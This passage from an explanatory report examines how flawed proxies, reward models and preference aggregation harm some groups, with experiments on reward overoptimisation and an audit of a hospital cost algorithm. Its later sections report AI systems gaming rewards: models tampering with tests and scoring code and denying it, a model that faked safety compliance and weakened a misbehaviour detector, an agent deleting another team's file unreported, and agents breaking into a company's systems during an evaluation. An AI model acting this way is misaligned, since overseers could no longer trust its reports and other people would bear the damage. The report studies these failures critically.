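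Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. If people instead reported how much they valued each answer, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average, −0.6 in the example, but people could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that people may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences when they vote.

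With three or more answers, the Borda count can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40, but B wins an average of 70 per cent of its comparisons and A only 60 per cent. Pooling therefore helps the minority by giving their first choice, B, the highest reward. If the company stops including C in the comparisons, A gets the highest reward instead, even though nobody ranked C first.

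*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that training on human feedback inherits from the Borda count. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's caution about the analogy with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as the company collects more data.

The 60–40 example also depends on people voting without error. If their votes are noisy in the way Bradley–Terry describes, someone who gains 1 votes for the advice 73 per cent of the time, and someone who loses 3 votes for it about 5 per cent of the time. The advice then wins only 46 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores it lower. Noisy votes carry some information about how strong people's preferences are, but not enough to correct the ranking when the stakes are high. If the majority gains 3 and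 the minority loses 10, the advice wins 57 per cent of comparisons even though average welfare falls by 2.2.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a related result about groups. They assume that the population consists of a fixed number of groups, each with its own pattern of preferences, and that group u provides a share η of the feedback. A single reward model then learns the weighted average of the groups' preferences. The alignment gap for a group is the reward, by the group's own standards, that it loses because the company didn't train the model on that group's preferences alone. They show that

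alignment gap ≥ K × ε × (1 − η).

K combines several constants, including β and a bound on the size of the reward model's features. ε is the amount by which group u's preferences are further from those of a chosen reference group than any other group's are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them and is the same for both, so the guaranteed minimum loss for a 5 per cent minority is 19 times the majority's. With more groups, the result requires ε to be positive, so it covers only a group that is the furthest from some other group.

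The share η is a share of the feedback, not of the people the system affects. Poor people could make up most of a chatbot's users and still have a small η if the company recruits few of them as raters.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on film reviews. They set up a majority that preferred positive text and a minority that preferred concise text. With a single reward model, the language model learned to write very positive text but not to keep it concise.

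Their remedy is to infer the groups from the data, fit a reward model to each, and train the chatbot to maximise the lowest group's expected reward. Given the true welfare figures, this max-min rule would exclude the advice in the 60–40 example, because the minority loses 3 with it and nothing without it. But the reward models still learn from votes. Suppose each group always votes the same way, and each model gives its group's favourite answer +1 and the other −1. The lowest expected reward is then highest when the chatbot includes the advice half the time, which reduces the average loss from 0.6 to 0.3. Max-min can also give up a large gain for nearly everyone to spare a few people a trivial loss.

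Another option is to leave preferences out of training and let users apply their own. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. One doctor may worry most about missing a case and another about unnecessary treatment. Both can use an accurate probability, each with a different cut-off. If the designers build one doctor's priorities into training, the model may stop distinguishing between patients whom the other doctor would treat differently, and no later adjustment can recover the difference. Gans proves that training without preferences is at least as good for every user under certain conditions, including that users can apply the probabilities correctly without effort. When that takes effort, building preferences in can be better. Training without preferences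 may therefore mainly benefit people with the time and skill to apply their own.

### When gaming costs some people more

A proxy can favour people who can more easily adapt to it, even when the same rule applies to everyone. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan model a decision-maker who announces a rule for accepting candidates. Candidates can then alter their measured features, but doing so is harder for one group than for the other.

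Suppose a lender uses a credit score to decide who gets a loan. Everyone with a true score of 60 or more would repay, a loan is worth $100 to any applicant, and applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Each extra point costs richer applicants $5 and poorer applicants $10, so richer applicants will buy up to 20 points and poorer applicants up to 10.

If the lender sets the pass mark at 80, it accepts exactly the right richer applicants but rejects poorer applicants with true scores from 60 to 69, who would have repaid. If it sets the mark at 70, it accepts exactly the right poorer applicants but also accepts richer applicants with true scores from 50 to 59, who won't repay. Any mark between the two produces both errors. In Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's model, the decision-maker's best rule also wrongly accepts some members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects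 some members of the disadvantaged one.

Even among successful applicants, poorer ones can pay more than richer ones with the same true score. If the pass mark is 80 and both applicants have a true score of 75, the poorer applicant spends $50 to qualify and the richer one spends $25.

The lender could avoid these errors by setting a mark of 80 for one group and 70 for the other, but it would have to know who belongs to which group, and discrimination law may forbid using different marks. The example also assumes that raising a score is pure manipulation. If people raise their scores by paying off debts, they may become more likely to repay, and the lender would want to encourage that, though cost would still determine who could do it.

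### Whose objective counts

In these examples, it matters whose welfare the designers were trying to serve. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects.

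In a hypothetical case, Mark builds a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network, and the system increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed by this, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out about the polarisation and changes nothing, the system did what he wanted, and only social alignment has failed.

A socially aligned system can still impose some external costs. For example, a company that builds a better product takes customers from its rivals, and most societies accept this. Korinek and Balwit also count falling wages as an external cost if AI displaces workers without creating enough new jobs. But a system that destroys some jobs may still be worth having.

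Weighing these effects requires a view about how to compare people's gains and losses. Korinek and Balwit describe a utilitarian standard, which adds up everyone's welfare, and a Rawlsian one, which looks only at the worst-off person. In the four-group example, both standards rank equality at (5, 5, 5, 5) above the start and the start above the final state. Only the utilitarian standard ranks the fourth row of the table above the start, because total welfare is higher there but the worst-off group has less. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if it respects the rankings on which a society broadly agrees, and they leave disputes like this one unsettled.

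LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that misalignment can arise in three ways:

- *Objectives*: the proxy doesn't match the goal.
- *Information*: people can't observe or verify what the system is doing.
- *Principals*: the system serves some people's goals at the expense of others'.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the others, and they can make each other worse. LaCroix's example is predictive policing. A model trained on arrest data directs more police to areas that were already heavily policed, which leads to more arrests there and more police in the next round. The residents are the most affected but have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it.

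LaCroix also proposes that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect a wider variety of people. He presents this as a claim about how these problems interact, not as a theorem. The claim is plausible for disagreement among principals, since a system that serves more kinds of people has more conflicting interests to satisfy. It seems less certain for problems of information, because wider use also gives more people a chance to notice a fault.

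Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, suggest treating the neglected effects as externalities and adding them to the objective. If f(x) is the cost of a decision x to the people who set the goals, the system would minimise

f(x) + γ × (harm to others) − δ × (benefit to others),

where γ and δ are weights that somebody has to choose. One of their examples is an office that assigns employees time slots at the water cooler to reduce queues. The schedule saves time but separates colleagues who would have talked to each other. The revised objective adds the cost of the conversations that a schedule prevents and subtracts the benefit of those it allows. Employees count as outsiders in this example even though they work for the company, because management left their goals out.

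Designers can also account for externalities by setting limits on a system's decisions. For a hiring system, Nokhiz and colleagues propose requiring that each group's selection rate be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, following an American guideline on employment discrimination. They concede that identifying everyone affected is difficult and that their method doesn't resolve conflicts of values.

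They trace neglected effects to ignorance, error or a focus on short-term interests. These explanations don't quite fit a Mark who understands the harm and is willing to profit from it indefinitely.

### Misspecification or a conflict of interest?

One objection to much of this section is that a company that wants revenue, and whose proxy accurately tracks revenue, has specified its objective correctly. Any harm to other people then comes from a conflict of interest, as when a factory pollutes a river, and has little to do with the difficulty of telling a machine what you want.

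This dispute is partly about words, because the objective is misspecified relative to the goals of the people harmed but not relative to the company's. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) uses "misaligned" for conflicts of interest between a principal and an agent, such as a homeowner and an estate agent. Mark's system serves its principal and harms third parties, so by that usage it counts as misaligned only if we take society to be the principal.

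I think the objection is correct about Mark and similar cases, which are poor evidence that designers struggle to specify what they want. But it doesn't cover everything in this section. A company that wants to maximise its users' average welfare can still train a chatbot that lowers that average, because votes don't measure how much people stand to lose. The lender in the credit example loses money on bad loans and turns away good customers, so it also has reasons to want a better measure.

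The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. When a proxy fails its operator, better measurement helps, and the operator has a reason to pay for it, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time. In a conflict of interest, better measurement can increase the harm. If the owner of the four-group feed earns money only from A and B, a more accurate proxy for profit will more reliably leave C and D with nothing. The remedy then has to change what the owner wants or is allowed to do, for example through a tax on external costs.

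Outsiders also need information to do this. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* cites a result from economics that a principal with complete information could write a contract that makes the agent act exactly as the principal wishes, even when their goals conflict. A regulator is far from having complete information about a platform, since the platform knows much more about what its system does.

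It is often hard to tell whether an operator is dismayed by a harm or indifferent to it. Mark's system produces the same polarisation either way, so an audit of outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. One test is whether the operator, after learning of the harm, would change the objective if doing so cost nothing. In practice changes do cost something, and a company that does nothing may be indifferent, unconvinced by the evidence or unable to find a better proxy.

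An AI system's energy use can both waste its owner's money and harm other people. A company pays for its chatbot's electricity, so it has a financial reason to correct a reward that leads the chatbot to pad its answers. But it usually doesn't pay for all the damage from the power station's emissions. LaCroix says this damage falls disproportionately on people with lower incomes. Even if the company eliminated the padding, it would have little financial reason to reduce the emissions from answers that its customers want.

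## Experiments: does a more capable optimiser do more damage?

The theorems in the last two sections do not show whether a more capable system does more harm. Researchers can test this by keeping the proxy fixed, making the optimiser stronger and measuring the effect on the true objective.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulated worlds

Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with four existing simulators. In these, a program either drives some of the cars on a highway, sets the strictness of social distancing in a city modelled on Austin, Texas, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies for these simulators and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (the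 adjustable numbers inside a network) as the smallest, depending on the simulator. The researchers scored every network on the true reward, which they had also written.

| World | Flaw in the proxy | Does true reward fall? | Is the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
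| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses medical risk instead of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

True reward fell with five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four cases. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change a phase transition. Once a network passes a certain size, it switches to a different kind of behaviour, the proxy score jumps and the true reward drops sharply.

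The car that does not merge is one of the four cases. The program receives the position and speed of its own cars and their immediate neighbours, and sets the acceleration of each of its cars. Smaller networks learn to merge, while larger ones stop their cars on the ramp and keep them there, which raises the average speed but makes the average journey much longer. A city that tested a small network and then upgraded to a larger one would have had no warning of this from the earlier results.

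In the epidemic simulation, the program can tighten the rules, relax them or leave them alone. Larger networks tighten them earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals fill up, and so keep both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public may resent restrictions when few people are visibly ill. A health official might well prefer the larger networks' policy. Like every experiment of this kind, this one measures harm only relative to the researchers' view of what people want.

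The insulin controller is the experiment most relevant to inequality. Larger networks reduce the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they also give more insulin. Using prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, Pan and colleagues found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. One visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, so the larger network must have used more extra insulin than that for each visit it prevented. A poorer patient might therefore not choose the larger network. But the "true reward" here counts only money, and such a patient may also care a great deal about not collapsing.

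Greater capability can also help, even with a flawed proxy. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewards the plane for surviving and penalises it for shooting, while the true reward is the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. (Some agents instead found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on.)

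Network size is only one kind of optimisation power. The proxy that undervalues smooth movement in Riverraid did no harm as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy about the same. In the epidemic simulation, true reward tended to fall slightly when more testing gave the program better information.

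Most of the proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, both early in training and at the end. Only average speed, used as a substitute for journey time, was negatively correlated with it. The most highly correlated proxies didn't fail, so checking the correlation beforehand is worth doing, though it wouldn't have ruled out several of the proxies that failed.

The researchers picked the nine proxies to study misspecification, so the five failures can't be used to estimate how often real proxies fail. The experiment does establish that a system can behave well merely because it isn't capable enough to find the harmful strategy.

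### Spotting the switch without seeing the true reward

A policy's behaviour might reveal a phase transition even if trends don't warn of one. Pan and colleagues used a detector to compare unknown policies with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results. At regular intervals, the detector compared the unknown policy's likely actions with what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation. Larger differences made the unknown policy more suspect.

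They measured success with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and random guessing scores 50 per cent.

The detectors' AUROC ranged from about 45 to 89 per cent. The epidemic test had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, giving 42 pairs. One detector averaged the differences between the actions over time and ranked 19 of those pairs correctly, an AUROC of 45 per cent. Another used the range of the differences and ranked 37 correctly, or 88 per cent, but it scored only 57 per cent on the traffic proxy that counts speed near the merge. Each of the three detectors fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, so someone who didn't already know the flaw would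 have trouble choosing between them.

A more basic limitation is that the method measures how unusual a policy is, and a policy much better than the trusted one will also look unusual.

### How far a learned reward can take a language model

The rewards in those worlds were formulas, but developers of language models often use a learned reward model, whose errors are harder to list. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far answers can be optimised against such a model before they get worse.

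Gao and colleagues couldn't afford to have people judge every answer, so they used the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true objective instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

One of their two ways to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means more optimisation. They measured the resulting change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, between the original distribution of answers and the distribution after selection. For best-of-n,

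KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

They then defined the distance d as the square root of KL and found that the true score, relative to where it started, follows

R(d) = d(a − bd).

The coefficient a describes how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and b how quickly the improvement wears off. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true score rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Beyond d = 10, the selected answer is worse on average than one picked at random.

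These values make the arithmetic easy, but they would describe a very robust reward model. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2, and the true score rose and then fell. They had chosen the formula using no more than 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

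They attribute most of b to answers that differ from anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, selection can favour answers padded well past the length at which more words help.

Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, R(d) = d(a − b ln d), but moves the language model much further from its original behaviour for the same improvement. The same distance therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

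### The larger language model did not overoptimise more

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model for both. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. The two models' true scores peaked at almost the same distance, although the researchers had expected the larger model's to peak much earlier. The gap between the proxy score and the true score was also almost the same. The results were similar whether the reward model was small or large.

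The two experiments varied different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Pan and colleagues. Pan's networks learned to drive or give insulin from scratch, and only the larger ones found certain strategies. Gao's language models had already learned to write from a large amount of text and then from human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues suggest that extra size may have made the model better at imitating those demonstrations without making it search any harder for flaws in the reward model.

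They acknowledge that two sizes is a small sample. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Because another model replaced the human raters, the experiment leaves out any mismatch between what raters choose and what they want.

The size of the reward model mattered more. As it grew, b fell smoothly, so the same optimisation did less damage. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A company that enlarges both its language model and its reward model may therefore see less overoptimisation.

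Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's comparisons, but this doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Because these weaker models tended to pad their answers more, the results are evidence against a simple link between capability and resource use.

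### How much data it takes to keep up

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence from the original model, σ the spread in the true quality of answers, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

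σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

While K is smaller than the logarithm, more optimisation can improve quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Collecting more data raises the limit on the gain slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the amount of data. If 2pM is 1,000, the gain can't exceed about 3.7σ. With a thousand times as much data, the limit rises to about 5.3σ, an improvement of 41 per cent. To double the divergence that the data can support, the company roughly has to square the amount of data.

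The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others and follows a bell curve, which is clearly false of real answers. But in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, the formula still explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in the results. So a better evaluator can offset a stronger optimiser, but the resources needed to keep up rise steeply.

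### Agents that can reach the scoring code

Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking changes as models become more capable, from padding and flattery to manipulating the evaluator and finally to tampering with tests and tools. A chatbot can only write answers for a reward model to score, but a coding agent can run programs, open files and sometimes edit the tests that determine its score.

Frontier models have reached that last stage. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, found models from several developers exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting a task's set-up to get impossibly high scores (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). METR also found that the models understood that users didn't want this, and that they disavowed cheating when asked about it. Misunderstanding the task therefore can't fully explain the cheating, and a model that understands people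 better won't necessarily cheat less.

A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The American standards agency NIST warns evaluators to pay more attention to loopholes as models get better at solving problems, partly because models may have had a chance to learn to exploit them in training.

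Cheating can be hard to count. The tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) include opportunities for subtle shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from information that accompanies the task, as well as for outright tampering.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to catch agents that cheat at programming, for instance by writing the expected test results into the code. The three methods were extra tests that the agent never saw, a check for edited test files, and a language model as judge. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

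### Whether cheating spreads

A model that cheats on programming exercises is a nuisance to its developer, but the problem is wider if training on such exercises also changes how the model behaves elsewhere. Two studies by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached different results on whether this happens.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the earlier experiment, from November 2025. Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and fake compliance with safety rules. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback fixed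 its behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

The model misbehaved more widely when the researchers' training instructions strictly forbade reward hacking, but this wider misbehaviour fell sharply when the instructions permitted it. Anthropic calls giving this permission inoculation prompting. The suggested explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with lying and sabotage.

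*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates the spread of misbehaviour and the benefit of inoculation prompting in a simple, openly available environment. Training in environments that are harder to cheat also reduced the misbehaviour. Giving the model documents meant to instil a harmless view of reward hacking did not prevent the spread, even though behavioural tests suggested the model had adopted this view.

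According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst environments they could find. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on benchmarks. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the researchers added a prompt saying that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

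Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may have understood its cheating as a way to get through training, so it had no reason to act maliciously elsewhere. This explanation fits the results on inoculation prompting, but the two Anthropic studies also used different models and training, and nobody has isolated the cause.

Much ordinary work resembles a graded task, which limits how reassuring the later result is. For example, a company might tell a customer-service agent that its rating depends on how many complaints it closes, and the agent can close complaints without resolving them. We don't know whether Hacker Opus would treat such a job as a test.

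### Cheating rates across current models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, suggests that capability alone does not determine how often models cheat, since the strongest models are not the ones that cheat most. Its reward-hacking score, which covers 20 models, is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1 per cent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same figures, along with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 per cent of runs, according to Gray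 Swan. Such large differences between models of the same period suggest that how developers train their models matters at least as much as how capable the models are.

These figures are less precise than they look. A model would average 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. Adding one scenario in which it always cheated would raise its rate to about 4.6 per cent, slightly above the rates of the two Claude models. The choice of scenarios alone could therefore explain the gap between 1 and 4 per cent, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 4 and 60.

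Gray Swan is an AI security company, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that models need testing. It keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking them. UA.News reports that the company pays for its public assessments and keeps editorial control. It developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, but this doesn't look like favouritism, because Nvidia's own open-weight models (models that anyone can download) were among the worst reward hackers.

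A low rate of cheating can also have more than one cause. The model may have learned to do the task as intended, or it may have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that its developer checks for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the similar case of an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look for coins, so it performed perfectly until somebody moved the coin.

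A rate also does not measure damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a tracker that includes an example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The task measured free space, and the deletion affected people who had no part in setting the task. This is harmless on a test server, but a real team could lose days of work.

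### A shared resource and no flawed reward

A shared resource can be damaged even without a bad proxy. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a set of simulations in which several language-model agents share a resource and can discuss how to use it. In one, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit.

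Together the agents can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, which is 10 each. If each takes 12 instead, the first month's catch leaves 40 tonnes, which grows to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grows to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tonnes but only 40 are left, so a small excess empties the lake in three months.

Only the strongest models that Piatti and colleagues tested sustained the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

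GovSim doesn't test proxy failure, because its agents weren't trained on a misspecified reward for fishing. The weaker agents seem to have failed largely because they didn't work out the consequences of their choices, a kind of failure that greater capability should reduce. If each agent were trained to maximise its own catch, a more capable one might empty the lake more efficiently, or it might hold back to catch more over a year. The outcome would depend heavily on the period over which the reward counted.

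### When capability makes a bad proxy worse

The damage a more capable optimiser does depends mostly on which behaviour would score highest on the proxy, even if weaker systems haven't found it. In the pacifist version of Riverraid, flying well earned both the proxy and the true reward, so agents that flew better scored higher on both. In the highway task, the best way to raise average speed was to keep cars off the highway, and small networks were safe only because they hadn't found this strategy. To judge whether an upgrade is dangerous, designers should therefore look for harmful ways to score highly on the proxy rather than rely on the current version's good behaviour.

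This reasoning assumes that the proxy stays the same. Developers can repair training environments and enlarge reward models, and the low cheating rates of some recent models suggest that this can work. But developers' incentive is strongest for failures that annoy paying customers or embarrass them on a public benchmark. The insulin controller would pass any test that measured only medical risk, and its extra cost would fall on the patients least able to pay. None of the experiments on current language models compares the losses of rich and poor users, so there is still very little evidence that capability increases inequality through bad proxies.

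A more capable system can also cheat less often but do more harm when it does. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A weaker system could not have done this however often it tried. People also give more work to systems they trust. If the cheating rate falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent while the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, the total number of cases of cheating doubles.

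## Audits of systems in use: unequal outcomes

The experiments on current language models didn't compare how rich and poor users fared. Audits can come closer to doing so, because they study systems that already affect people and compare outcomes across groups. Working out why the outcomes differ is usually harder.

Unequal outcomes have at least three possible explanations. The system may have the wrong target, such as spending in place of medical need. Its data may cover too few members of a group or describe them less accurately. Or the target and the data may both be sound, and the system accurately reflects discrimination that already exists in society. For example, a lender that predicts repayment perfectly will still turn away more members of a group that employers underpay. These explanations often combine, but they call for different remedies, since collecting more data won't correct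 a wrong target and neither step will raise an underpaid group's wages.

### A hospital programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. This help is expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who needs it most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used commercial tool. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

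The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of their care in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost were automatically put forward for the programme. Those above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. Their main sample consisted of 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

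Yet the program predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care subsequently cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. An accurate prediction of spending would therefore understate how much care they needed.

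To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, Black patients' share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The second figure measures the gap and isn't a forecast of whom a better program would select. The swaps use information about patients' health that wasn't available when the program made its predictions. They also go in only one direction, so a sick White patient below the cut-off never moves up.

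### Changing the target variable

A more realistic test is to train new models on different targets. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three, using the same patients, inputs and method for each. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

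| Target variable | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled Black patients' share of the selected group. The new group accounted for about a quarter less spending and about 40 per cent more illness than the old one. All three targets are highly correlated and a hospital could defend any of them, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice.

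This comparison isolates the effect of the wrong target unusually well. The models differ only in their target, so a shortage of Black patients in the data can't explain the difference between them. Discrimination in society may still explain why spending doesn't match need. Poorer patients can have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, even with insurance, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Their own data can't determine how much each cause contributes.

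The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Like the stroke records that Thomas and Uminsky describe, it misses illness that no doctor has diagnosed. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the true gap in health is larger than the one in the study.

Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but there is little sign that they corrected the program's mistakes. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rates, would have made the share 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

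The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. In 2019 they hoped to include an improved target in a later version of the product. Neither this plan nor the 84 per cent reduction, which comes from a test on past data, establishes that patients benefited.

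### Later work on the hospital case

Later researchers have mostly used this case to study how to find or avoid the same error. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method called AEquity, which identified the least biased of the three targets from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the data. A hospital might therefore be able to compare targets before it trains a full model.

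*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, published in 2024, examines how the choice of inputs affects who gets into the programme when the target is spending. More inputs usually make a model better at predicting its target, but a model that predicts spending more accurately can be worse at ranking patients by how sick they are. For example, two patients may be equally sick, but one spends less on care because she lives an hour from the nearest clinic. A model without data on where they live may give them the same score. If the developers add the distance to a clinic, the model can predict her lower spending and will rank her below the other patient.

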